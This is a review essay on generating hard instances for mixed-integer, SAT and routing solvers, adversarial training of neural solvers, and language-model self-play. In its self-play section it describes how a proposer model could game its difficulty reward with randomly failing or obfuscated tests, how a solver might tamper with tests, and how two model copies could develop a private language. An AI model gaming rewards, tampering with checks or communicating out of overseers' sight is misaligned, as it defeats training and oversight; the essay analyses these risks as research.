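FunSearch leaves the language model unchanged and has to start again for each problem. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to write hard mixed-integer programs. After training, it writes them without calling a solver.

A mixed-integer solver begins with a *relaxation*, which lets whole-number variables take fractional values. In one of the paper's examples, customers need 30 units. One warehouse costs 20 to open and can supply 28 units, and another costs 70 and can supply 32. The cheapest valid plan opens both warehouses and costs 144 including deliveries, while the relaxation opens 14/15 of the first and 1/15 of the second, at a cost of about 80. The solver then adds *cuts*, constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding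 the best valid one. If a gap between the two costs remains, the solver splits the problem into cases, called *nodes*, until it has proved which plan is best.

In training, the model writes 64 instances for each prompt, and a solver called SCIP tries each one. The reward is

R = V × (0.70 H + 0.15 S + 0.15 D)

V is 1 for a valid instance and 0 otherwise. A valid instance must parse, match the requested problem type and have a finite optimal value. Three further checks exclude unbounded continuous variables, coefficients of very different sizes, and constraints that let one binary variable control a sum of others. These can make an instance look hard when the underlying decision isn't.

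H measures hardness as a weighted average of two terms, each capped at 1. The first has a weight of three-quarters and is ln N / ln 5000, where N is the number of nodes. The second has a weight of one-quarter and is the gap left after the cuts, as a share of the optimum, divided by 10 per cent. S falls as the number of variables moves away from the requested size, so the model gains little by writing bigger problems. D is higher for structures that are rare among the 64.

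In the paper's worked example, the solver needs 1,207 nodes and the gap is 6.4 per cent. The two parts of hardness are 0.833 and 0.643, which give a hardness score H of 0.786. With S at 0.97 and D at 0.42, the reward is 0.759. A valid instance that SCIP solved without branching and with no gap left would get a reward of at most 0.30.

The researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on problems of gradually increasing size, up to 225 variables. They tested it on facility location, which generalises the warehouse example, and on max-cut, which divides a network into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest total weight. Each entry compares the model before and after training:

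| Variables | Facility location, valid (%) | Facility location, median nodes | Max-cut, valid (%) | Max-cut, median nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111–170 | 72.7 → 91.8 | 22 → 109 | 85.9 → 89.1 | 41 → 142 |
| 171–225 | 86.7 → 96.5 | 224 → 391 | 91.8 → 89.8 | 81 → 364 |
| 226–350 | 82.0 → 94.9 | 293 → 710 | 95.3 → 96.1 | 423 → 1,002 |
| 351–500 | 75.8 → 84.4 | 420 → 1,014 | 97.3 → 76.6 | 1,350 → 2,578 |

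Fewer max-cut problems were valid at the largest size, mostly because of unfinished text. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters also improved, and median node counts rose by factors of 1.6 to 15.6. A third problem type, packing items into several knapsacks, stayed easy for every model.

The improvement is real but narrower than the title suggests. The prompt already contains the full mathematical form of the problem, recommended dimensions and ranges for most of the numbers, so the model mainly has to learn which numbers make the problem hard for SCIP. The model also still writes trivial problems. For facility location problems with 171 to 225 variables, the middle 95 per cent of node counts ranged from 1 to 3,539. Singla and colleagues trained each version of the model only once.

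### Gaps in a relaxation

A generator can target the *integrality gap*, the ratio between the relaxation's optimum and the true optimum. The gap depends on the problem's formulation but not on the solver. A large gap limits what any algorithm can guarantee if its solutions are judged only against that relaxation.

Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*, searched for large gaps with PatternBoost, which alternates between two steps. Local search makes small changes to a set of constructions and keeps the improvements. A small transformer then trains on the best constructions and proposes more.

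The main result concerns equal squares on a plane. The task is to hit every square with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible, and the relaxation allows fractions of lines. The largest gap previously known was 3/2, from four squares that need three lines but only two in the relaxation. The search found 20 squares that need four lines but only 13/5 in the relaxation, a gap of 20/13, or about 1.54. An exact program confirmed both numbers.

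The researchers then had the search build squares from two sets of intervals, one for each axis, arranged in a staircase pattern. The pattern provided a template for proving how many lines the squares need, and the gap rose to 14/9, or about 1.56. The true maximum is between 14/9 and 1.93.

The transformer contributed very little. On the squares problem, it produced one of the 221 improvements; the starting constructions and local search produced the rest. A transformer seven times as large did no better. Only one of the 27 versions of the search beat 3/2, and it found its best result within half an hour of a 24-hour run. On two other geometric problems, the search didn't reach the best known bounds.

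### Other solvers, settings and sizes

The most direct test of whether hardness belongs to the instance is to try another solver. Fravel and colleagues did this for SAT and for flow shops of three sizes, with these times in seconds:

| Instance | Solver used in the search | Time | Other solver | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT formula | Fastest of three | 12.0 | Kissat | 9.2 |
| SAT formula | Fastest of three | 12.0 | March | 0.63 |
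| 6 jobs, 4 machines | CP-SAT | 18.2 | CP Optimizer | 0.33 |
| 6 jobs, 4 machines | CP Optimizer | 0.54 | CP-SAT | 0.78 |
| 8 jobs, 4 machines | CP Optimizer | 7.24 | CP-SAT | Over 60 |
| 10 jobs, 5 machines | CP Optimizer | 238.6 | CP-SAT | Over 600 |

A second SAT formula gave similar results, taking Kissat 10.2 seconds and March 0.42. Kissat works on the same principle as the three solvers used in the search, whereas March looks ahead before each choice. Some of the hardness still carried over to March, since its 0.63 seconds is about five times as long as it took on the random formula near the threshold. When the researchers included both Kissat and March in the search, they got a formula that took even the fastest of four solvers 1.36 seconds, although making it hard for more kinds of solver left it less hard for each.

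Singla and colleagues solved their instances again with HiGHS and Gurobi, which were not used in training. Problems generated by the trained 12-billion-parameter model still had the highest median node counts, except for the smallest facility location problems solved with Gurobi, which were mostly too easy to rank.

An earlier version of the reward, which used HiGHS and measured the gap before the cuts, led the model to write loosely linked constraints that HiGHS handled badly. HiGHS solved at most 6 per cent of the resulting instances without branching, while SCIP and Gurobi solved between a third and more than half. SCIP needed 8 to 10 times as many nodes when its first round of cuts was switched off, which means that much of the apparent hardness was a weakness that good cuts repair.

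Solver settings mattered less for the facility problems the final model generated. The best setting the researchers found shortened the average solving time by 16 per cent on 24 new instances. For the generated max-cut problems, the best setting turned cuts off altogether. With cuts off, SCIP also did better on problems the model hadn't written. It solved 35 of 40 auction problems from another library within ten seconds, up from 14.

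Testing how hardness changes with size requires a generator or a family of instances, because a single instance has a fixed size. The trained 12-billion-weight model kept an advantage of about 1.9 to 2.4 times in median nodes at sizes above those it had trained on. On the fuel instances of Nikoleit and colleagues, the ratio got worse with size. In two dimensions, it rose from 1.25 with 6 canisters to 3.68 with 126, although nobody has proved that it keeps rising. The bin-packing ratio provably approaches 1.5, but only for Best-Fit with the items in random order. Packing the items from largest to smallest fills both bins exactly.

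### The cost of supplying correct answers

Some generators must also supply the correct answer to each instance, for example to train a solver. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster proved in 2020 that no efficient generator of this kind can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem, assuming that NP and coNP are different. For SAT, this assumption means that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability.

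If a fast program turns a string of random digits into a formula with a correct label, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", those digits are a short proof of the label, because anyone can run the program on them and get the same formula and label. If the program could produce every formula, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, which contradicts the assumption. So the program must miss some formulas, and those it produces form an easier problem, in which both answers always have short proofs.

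"Easier" has a technical meaning here, and an easier problem can still be hard in practice. A program can multiply two large primes and pose the product as a factoring problem, with the answer already stored. No published method lets an ordinary computer find the factors quickly. With such problems, Professor Grouse in Impagliazzo's story could embarrass Gauss and still show the class the answer.

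The theorem does not apply to searches that use an exact solver, because the solver may take exponential time. But the running time grows quickly with instance size, which helps explain why the instances have only 20 cities or a few hundred variables. The model of Singla and colleagues generates instances quickly but does not provide their optimal values, so anyone who needs those values still has to solve each instance.

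### What would show hardness for every solver

No single instance can be hard for every program, because some program has the answer to that instance stored. So hardness that doesn't depend on the solver has to be a property of a growing family of instances or of a random distribution over them.

Even a proof of hardness usually covers only one kind of reasoning. Pigeonhole formulas encode an impossible claim, for example that 12 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 11. As these formulas grow, *resolution*, the type of logic behind most SAT solvers, needs exponentially long proofs to refute them. In tests by Fravel and colleagues, one ordinary solver ran for more than 60 seconds on the 12-pigeon formula. A solver that first looks for symmetries finished in 0.009 seconds, because the pigeons are interchangeable.

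Some of the results on answer quality hold for every algorithm. No method of nesting clusters can do better than 1.618 on those points, because no better nesting exists. But this doesn't show how long it takes to find the best nesting.

The most convincing evidence available that a family of instances takes a long time to solve would be a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could solve typical instances quickly could also solve another problem that people have long tried and failed to solve. Cryptographers justify many of their systems this way. None of the four generators from 2026 has such a proof.

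Without a reduction, the best test is to publish the generator and invite people to write solvers that can solve its instances quickly. Solver designers could generate as many instances as they wanted and build a solver for that family alone, as someone eventually did for pigeonhole formulas. If solvers of quite different designs still took several times longer with each fixed increase in size, the hardness would probably come from the problems themselves. The published tests used existing solvers, adapted to the generated instances only by changing a few of SCIP's settings.

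## Whether solvers trained on generated hard instances generalise

Training on a hard instance is useful only if it improves performance on other instances. Most of the learners in this research are *neural combinatorial solvers*, networks that take a whole instance as input and predict the answer or build it step by step. For the travelling salesman problem, a network might take the positions of the cities and repeatedly choose which to visit next. Reinforcement learning can train it by penalising tour length, without needing examples of the best tours. The trained network then solves new instances quickly, without a classical solver's long search.

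Researchers usually place the training cities uniformly at random in a square, which spreads them fairly evenly in large instances. A network can learn strategies that suit this spacing, and training does not correct them if they fail on other layouts. In *ASP*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested one such network, the Attention Model (AM), after moving each city by a normally distributed random amount. With 50 cities, AM's tours were 66 per cent longer than the best ones. Tours built by farthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly adds the city furthest from the current tour, were only 6 per cent longer than the best.

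### Attacks with a known correct answer

In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) changed instances only in ways whose effect on the answer they could prove. This avoided a problem in testing image classifiers, where altering a picture can change what it shows, making some failures debatable.

For a satisfiable formula, they start from one assignment that makes it true, and can add or delete terms as long as every clause keeps at least one term that this assignment makes true. In an unsatisfiable formula, they can delete terms as long as no clause becomes empty, because deletion only removes ways of satisfying a clause. They can also add clauses, since the existing ones already contradict each other.

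For the travelling salesman problem, the attack adds cities. Suppose the best tour is 100 km long, and a detour to a new city adds 3 km between two neighbours on that tour and more between any other pair of cities. Removing the new city from any tour leaves a tour of the old cities, which must be at least 100 km long. Every tour that includes the new city is therefore at least 103 km long, so the best one is the original tour with the 3 km detour.

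Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a network that passes messages between a formula's clauses and variables to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. They trained it on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and searched for damaging changes with a version of projected gradient descent. On satisfiable formulas, a single step of the search cut accuracy from 79 to 26 per cent, while random changes cut it only to 74. The full attack, which could change 5 per cent of the terms, pushed accuracy below 20 per cent. Changing 0.2 per cent of the terms brought it below 50 per cent. Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deleting terms caused a wrong prediction about 30 per cent of the time.

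The attack exploited the network's own weaknesses rather than producing formulas that were hard in general. Two classical solvers refuted the altered unsatisfiable formulas faster than the originals. On the altered satisfiable formulas, they took about as long as on the originals or somewhat longer, but still well under a millisecond.

Geisler and colleagues then trained the network for another ten passes through the data, with altered formulas included. As a control, they trained another network on 10 per cent more ordinary formulas. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

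| Test formulas | Ordinary training | More formulas | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| SATLIB, an outside benchmark | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |

Adversarial training recovered only 4 or 5 points under attack, but it also helped a little on larger formulas. The drop on SATLIB is within the variation between runs. The control is slightly unfair, because the ten extra passes amount to 17 per cent more training, not counting the computation spent on the attacks.

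On the travelling salesman problem, an attack that added five cities to 20-city instances raised one network's average optimality gap above 2 per cent. Farthest insertion, a simple rule, has a gap of 2.3 per cent on ordinary instances, so the attack removed most of the network's advantage over it. The study did not test adversarial training on this problem.

### A curriculum that follows the solver's gap

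Zhang and colleagues published a *hardness-adaptive curriculum* for the travelling salesman problem in 2022. This kind of curriculum keeps adjusting the training instances to the solver's current weaknesses:

1. The solver attempts a batch of instances, and the program estimates how far each tour is from a reference.
2. A generator produces instances that are harder for this particular solver.
3. The solver trains on the batch, with more weight on instances where its gap is larger.
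4. The program measures the gaps again with the updated solver.

Suppose a solver's tours on three instances are 1, 3 and 6 per cent longer than their reference tours. If instances were weighted in proportion to these gaps, the third would get 60 per cent of the weight. When the reference is the best possible tour, the gap is the solver's regret as a share of that tour's length. A weaker reference takes less computation to find, but the gap can then be small on instances where both the reference and the solver do badly.

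### ASP's two alternating learners

ASP applies policy-space response oracles, the population version of double oracle, to a solver and a generator. The generator is a network that turns uniformly random cities into other arrangements and can calculate the exact probability of each. Training starts with 20 cities and goes as follows:

1. Train a new generator to produce instances with large gaps for the current mix of solvers.
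2. Train a new solver against the current mix of generators.
3. Add both to the population, measure the gap for every pairing, and recalculate the equilibrium mixes.
4. After several rounds, keep the best solver and the final mix of generators.
5. Test the solver on a target distribution. If its gap is below a threshold, add 20 cities and return to step 1, up to a maximum of 100.
6. Otherwise, train it further on all the sizes so far, favouring sizes where its gap has grown or fluctuated. After five unsuccessful attempts, move to the next size anyway.

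Calculating exact gaps during training takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues note that the generator can be trained without the reference. But a generator rewarded only for long tours could increase its reward by spreading the cities out, which also lengthens the best tour.

They applied ASP to AM and to POMO, a stronger network of the same general kind. They tested both on shifted random instances and on two public benchmark collections, TSPLIB for the travelling salesman problem and CVRPLIB for delivery routes with limited vehicle capacity. The entries are average gaps in per cent:

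| Solver | Shifted tours | TSPLIB | Shifted deliveries | CVRPLIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 41.67 | 10.69 | 11.72 | 10.74 |
| AM with ASP | 3.79 | 5.62 | 9.49 | 9.88 |
| POMO | 1.09 | 3.37 | 1.53 | 6.10 |
| POMO with ASP | 0.78 | 3.23 | 1.47 | 3.32 |
| OR-Tools (classical) | 3.21 | 4.19 | – | 9.52 |
| LKH3 (classical) | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

On the shifted instances, ASP used one network for all sizes, while the ordinary method used a separate network for each, which makes ASP's results more impressive. However, the TSPLIB result for POMO is weaker than it looks from the averages. Ordinary POMO found the shorter tour on 20 of the 35 instances, POMO with ASP on 12, and they tied on 3. ASP improved the average gap only because of one instance, d198. Without it, the average gap would be 2.7 per cent for ordinary POMO and 3.0 per cent with ASP.

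The gain on CVRPLIB is broader. POMO with ASP did better than ordinary POMO on about 70 per cent of the 53 instances, and ASP helped most where ordinary POMO failed badly. On one instance with 172 locations, the gap fell from 33 to 7 per cent.

### How much a larger network or mixed sizes would achieve

The most striking result, AM's improvement from 41.67 to 3.79 per cent, also involved a larger network. AM failed to train under ASP on the travelling salesman problem with its original three encoder layers, so Wang and colleagues added more. They did not report results on the shifted instances for the larger AM with ordinary training at each size, so the improvement can't be credited to ASP alone.

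One ASP experiment trained POMO and AM on uniform instances of all five sizes at once, with no adversary. POMO nearly matched its ASP-trained version on tours and did slightly worse on deliveries, so most of ASP's benefit for POMO may come from practising on several sizes. AM failed to learn tours this way and did poorly on deliveries, which suggests that the staged curriculum can at least make a weaker network trainable. The researchers did not test a random mixture of clustered, uniform and other layouts, which would be the natural alternative to a generator that searches for new layouts.

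Classical solvers still find slightly better solutions than POMO. LKH3 found the best known solutions to all the shifted instances. The exact solver Concorde took 35 seconds on the set with 100 cities, while POMO took 6 seconds with or without ASP.

### Evolving the heuristic as code

In *ACEvo*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write both the instance generators and the heuristics as programs, rather than training a network. The main heuristics took a table of distances and returned a penalty for each link. A classical local search used these penalties to improve a tour.

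In each of 20 rounds, the language model rewrote programs from both populations. The system favoured heuristics that had small gaps on the current hard instances, and generators that caused large gaps, while keeping some variety in each population. The model also compared old and new versions of a program, and its notes on what had changed went into later prompts.

Average gaps in per cent, on ordinary random instances and on instances from ACEvo's own generator, were as follows:

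| Heuristic | Ordinary, 400 cities | Ordinary, 1,000 cities | Hard, 400 cities | Hard, 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEvo | 0.86 | 1.66 | 5.48 | 7.67 |
| KGLS, designed by people | 0.85 | 1.65 | 7.29 | 7.79 |
| ReEvo, from a language model | 0.81 | 1.72 | 7.31 | 7.85 |
| FunSearch, from a language model | 0.74 | 2.41 | 10.00 | 9.05 |

ACEvo is clearly ahead only on the smaller hard instances, which come from the generator it evolved with. On ordinary instances, the hand-designed heuristic is just as good.

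TSPLIB is a better test because its instances come from outside the run. ACEvo matched or beat all its rivals on 56 of the 63 instances, and it had an advantage on many of the largest. On one instance with 1,379 cities, its gap was 1.12 per cent, compared with 1.79 for ReEvo. At least one rival did better on the other 7 instances, although Duan and colleagues describe ACEvo's gaps as consistently the lowest.

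When the researchers removed the adversarial feedback, the gap on hard instances rose from 8.10 to 11.43 per cent. This supports using an adversary for hard instances, but it doesn't show whether evolving heuristics on a fixed but varied set of random layouts would have done as well on TSPLIB.

### Problems with several objectives

A delivery company may care about both time and cost, and the fastest route may not be the cheapest. A solver then has to find a range of routes that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. Many neural solvers take a preference, such as 70 per cent weight on time, as an extra input and solve the problem once for each preference. Researchers score the resulting set of routes by its *hypervolume*, which rises as the trade-offs improve or cover a wider range.

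In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Multiple Objectives*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made instances harder for such solvers by changing the input numbers, such as city coordinates, in three small steps that worsened the solver's results under a given preference between the objectives. They repeated this for 101 preferences to build a pool of 10,100 hard two-objective instances. They then trained each solver for 200 more epochs on an equal mix of hard instances and fresh uniform ones. Before each update, they also tried small changes to the preference and trained on the one that gave the worst result.

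For the two-objective travelling salesman problem, these are the gaps in hypervolume, in per cent, before and after the extra training:

| Solver | Clustered, 100 cities | Uniform, 150 cities | Uniform, 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNH | 0.85 → −0.09 | 1.48 → 0.63 | 2.21 → 1.54 |
| PMOCO | 1.40 → 0.06 | 1.69 → 0.81 | 2.29 → 2.17 |

A negative gap means the network beat the reference, a classical method that only approximates the full range of trade-offs. That method took over three hours on the clustered instances, while the networks took about half a minute. The extra training also improved results on six public benchmark instances with 100 cities.

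These instances differ from the hard pool, so the solvers didn't just memorise their training problems. But Liu and colleagues had no control trained for 200 more epochs on uniform instances or random clusters, so part of the gain may come from longer training. They also generated the hard pool only once, from the original solver, and did not report a new attack on the finished solver. The Go experiments showed that success against old attacks is weak evidence of success against new ones.

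### Hard instances against ordinary ones

Geisler and colleagues argue that combinatorial problems don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Every altered instance has a provably correct answer, so a perfect solver would do best on both ordinary and attacked instances. But real networks have limited capacity and training, and NeuroSAT got worse when it was trained with attacks that were too strong. The researchers therefore let attacks change only 1 per cent of the terms in satisfiable formulas and altered only 5 per cent of the training instances.

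Solvers trained with ASP did worse on small instances. In the prize-collecting version of the travelling salesman problem, where the traveller can skip cities for a penalty, AM's gap fell from 29 to 12 per cent with 100 cities but rose from 3 to 12 per cent with 20. Some of this loss probably comes from using a single network instead of a separate network for each size. POMO's losses on small tours were slight, with a gap of 0.59 instead of 0.42 per cent at 50 cities. Wang and colleagues' main results don't include plain uniform instances, so they don't show how ASP affects performance on the distribution that ordinary solvers train on.

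The harm from training on hard instances therefore seems to depend on how many of them the solver gets and how large the network is. Mixing in ordinary instances is a sensible precaution, and the multi-objective solvers trained on such a mix improved even on larger uniform instances.

### A held-out generator and equal compute

None of these experiments isolates the value of an adversarial generator. To do that, researchers would train separate copies of the same network on uniform instances, on a broad random mixture of sizes and layouts, with a curriculum based on gaps, and with ASP. Each copy would get the same total compute, including any used for generators, attacks and reference solutions. Training a larger network on the random mixture, within the same compute limit, would test whether capacity matters more than the choice of instances.

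A separate team would build the test generator without seeing the training generators or solvers. The generator should not evolve instances against one of the competing networks, since those instances might be hard only for that network. The test would also include uniform and real-world instances, a new attack on each trained solver with the same attacker budget, and a classical solver given the same running time. Training each method several times would show whether the differences exceed chance, and reporting results for each instance would reveal cases like d198.

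If ASP beat the random mixture on the held-out generator, its search would have found weaknesses that matter beyond its own instances. Equal results would mean that the adversary had only added variety, and had used more compute than the random mixture to do so.

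## Whether language models can keep setting themselves useful problems

A combinatorial generator works on one kind of problem, in a format that someone has to choose. A language model can write theorems, programs and mathematics questions, so it could in principle set its own problems in all these areas and learn by solving them. The supply of problems would then depend on computation rather than on what people have already written. It is less clear whether the problems would stay useful for long.

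### The proposer and the solver

The idea is older than its use with language models. In 2017 Sukhbaatar and colleagues described *asymmetric self-play*, in which one copy of an agent, Alice, performs a task in a simulated world and another copy, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. Alice's reward increases with the time Bob takes relative to her, which favors tasks that are easy for her but still hard for him. Because she has to carry out each task herself first, she is unlikely to set impossible ones.

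Two systems from 2025 applied self-play to language models without using any human-written problems, although both start from models already trained on a great deal of human text. In Absolute Zero, a single model proposes programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the programs to check the answers. R-Zero trains a challenger and a solver on mathematics questions. It has no outside source of answers, so it treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct.

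One iteration of such a loop might go as follows:

1. **Propose.** The proposer writes a short program and an input, and asks what the program will print.
2. **Check.** A computer runs the program, confirms that it works and records the output.
3. **Attempt.** The solver tries the puzzle eight times, and its success rate s is the share of correct answers.
4. **Reward.** The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s.
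5. **Update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts both roles, and the next iteration begins.

The rule for the proposer's reward varies. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts its rule from Absolute Zero. A problem that fails the check earns −1, and a valid problem that the solver always or never solves earns −0.8. Any other problem earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.775 if one succeeds, 0.1 if four do, and −0.575 if seven do.

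Very hard problems are risky for the proposer, because eight attempts may all fail by chance. If the solver's true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26. (Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.) This is well below one half, the success rate that learnability favours.

### Winning without teaching anything

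The proposer does best by keeping the solver's success rate near a target, whether or not the solver learns anything. In chess, by contrast, a player can gain only by winning, and beating an improving opponent takes better chess. The game between proposer and solver also isn't zero-sum, because both lose when a problem is impossible, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

Suppose the proposer could write a test that draws two new random bits on each attempt and passes only if the solver has guessed both correctly. Any guess would succeed a quarter of the time. The proposer would earn an average reward of 0.37, almost the highest possible, but the solver could not improve with practice.

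Wei and colleagues call a proposer that can do this a *dominant challenger*, and they argue that it is hard to rule out. In their system, a model plants bugs in software and then tries to repair them. A model that writes the tests could make them fail at random. If the rules required tests to give the same result every time, the model could have them compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code, so that each different repair would pass or fail arbitrarily. If the tests were fixed in advance, the model could hide a random failure in the software and scramble the rest of the code until the solver could not find the change.

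A *tunnel-vision challenger* needs less freedom. In one of their examples, long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves, so the success rate stays on target while the solver practises nothing else. The proposer can also keep the success rate on target by chaining problems together. If the solver gets each part right 70 per cent of the time, it gets a chain of four right 24 per cent of the time. When the solver reaches 90 per cent on each part, a chain of 13 brings the success rate back to 25 per cent.

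These arguments concern what a sufficiently clever proposer could do, and Wei and colleagues point out that a model unaware of how its training works may never find such strategies. They still conclude that this kind of self-play should stay shallow, a surprising recommendation from a paper that hopes for superintelligent programmers and cites AlphaZero as an example to follow. They advise developers to base the problems on large, varied collections of real data and to keep the proposer close to its original instructions. They also warn against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human writing, since two copies could settle on a private way of communicating.

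### Bugs in real software

Self-Play SWE-RL follows this advice by starting from real code repositories. One model with 32 billion weights acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, and creates a bug by removing code or reversing past changes. It also weakens the tests that would have caught the bug. The solver sees the broken code and the deleted parts of the tests, which specify what the software should do.

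Automatic checks reject a bug unless the tests passed before the change and some fail afterwards. Another check reverts each altered file separately and requires at least one failing test to pass again, so that every altered file contributes to the bug. Before marking a repair, the system restores the original test files in case the solver has tampered with them. The solver's failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix, because they resemble programmers' mistakes more closely than missing code does.

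After 150 training steps, the model's score had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is well above that benchmark's evaluation noise of about 2 points. Throughout training, the model also outscored a version trained on issues and tests written or selected by people. The test issues were described in ordinary language, unlike the solver's training problems, so the skill carried over to a different form of task.

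Training on new problems seems to help. A model that trained only on repairing bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept making new bugs. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, without further instructions, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less from them.

The reward for difficulty, however, contributed almost nothing. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a reward that ignored the solver and depended only on whether a bug passed the checks, the results were nearly as good. They suspect that a single noisy number is too little for the proposer to learn from. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on fresh, valid problems based on real code, but weak evidence for having an adversary search for hard ones. It also ran for only 150 steps, which is too few to show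 whether the gains would last.

### Collapse into one topic

In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) reran R-Zero on a model with 4 billion weights, and the generated problems became repetitive within a few rounds. To measure variety, Mishra sorted a standard collection of competition problems into 128 groups by meaning, then assigned each generated question to the nearest group. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 groups. After four rounds, the questions covered only 65 groups, and the ten largest groups held 80 per cent of them, up from 61 per cent.

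One group had 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all were about finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with small changes to the polynomials. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares only the wording of questions within a batch, so it can't detect the same question in different words. It also keeps no record of earlier rounds.

Mishra's alternative, Prism, remembers how often each group has come up. Its reward for a question is

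g(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/m))

where n is the recent count for the question's group and m is the average count over all groups. The factor g(p) depends on how often the solver's answers agree. It is highest at 75 per cent agreement and zero outside the range from 50 to 90 per cent. The second factor is 6 for a group with no recent questions, 2.84 for an average group and 1.09 for one with four times the average count.

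Prism's questions covered 107 groups, and its solver beat R-Zero's on all seven mathematics benchmarks by about 1 to 4 points. But the coverage result follows partly from using the same groups for the reward and the measurement. The accuracy gains are also sensitive to the 5 in the formula. On one benchmark of 500 problems, Prism scored 81.0 per cent and R-Zero 79.6, but Prism fell to 78.3 when Mishra reduced that number to 1 and to 78.8 when he raised it to 8. He reports no repeated runs that would show how much scores vary by chance. The experiment clearly shows collapse into a few topics, but gives much weaker evidence that the collapse harmed the solver.

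### Collapse into convoluted theorems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran the loop for much longer, on theorems in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. They gave a solver with 7 billion weights a fixed set of 3,323 problems to see how many it could eventually solve. In each round, the solver attempted every problem eight times. For each problem still unsolved, a second copy of the model, the *conjecturer*, wrote a related theorem that was meant to be easier, and the solver attempted that too.

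A third copy, the *Guide*, scores the new theorem, giving up to 5 points for relevance to the unsolved problem, up to 2 more for a simple conclusion, and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the whole score to zero. The conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. For example, if a theorem has a Guide score of 6 and the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the reward is 6 × 7/8, or 5.25, before rescaling.

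When the researchers removed the Guide, more than 80 per cent of the generated theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 per cent in the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length. Extra alternatives can make a theorem awkward to prove without adding any useful mathematics. The conjecturer produced more theorems that the solver could train on, but these theorems didn't help it solve more of the original problems. With the Guide, the conjecturer's theorems stayed close to the originals in length and form. For one geometry problem, it proposed a version that assumed an order for the lengths of the sides, which is a natural case to consider in a proof.

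After about 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the smaller model, which had trained on those problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, with a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The result shows that self-play can make up for size on a chosen set of problems, but there was no test on other problems.

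The better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the number of attempts and other texts the model has generated, R_C is the share of problems solved by then, and R₀ is the initial share. A is the level that the curve approaches, C_mid is its midpoint, and B sets its steepness. The fitted A was 7 per cent higher with self-play than with reinforcement learning alone, and self-play passed the fitted limit of reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds.

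The Guide accounts for only a small part of that gain. Without it, the fitted limit was 65.5 per cent instead of 67.1. That 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the shift of about 1.1 points from refitting the main curve to random halves of the data. The unsolved problems in the conjecturer's prompt made a larger difference. When the researchers removed both the Guide and those problems, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning alone. A conjecturer that saw the unsolved problems but was never trained gave results in between, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that conjecturer could write. Collapse was therefore easy to see in the theorems but lowered the solver's limit only slightly, at least while each new theorem still had to start from a real problem.

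The solver can also cause a collapse. With a different training algorithm, its answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next. It then solved most theorems either every time or never, so the conjecturer received no reward and couldn't learn. The algorithm that worked best trained the solver only on problems it solved at most half the time.

### What ties the problems to the outside world

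These systems use outside help to suggest problem topics and to check answers, and the table separates these two uses. In SPICE (2025), a model writes questions from documents. OPT-Zero trains a model to turn descriptions of planning problems into mathematics.

| System | Source of the problems | Check on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | The model itself | Most common answer |
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Running the program |
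| SPICE | Documents | Answer taken from the document |
| Self-Play SWE-RL | Real code | The software's tests |
| Bailey and colleagues' prover | Unsolved theorems | Proof checker |
| OPT-Zero | Its own earlier problems | Optimisation solver |

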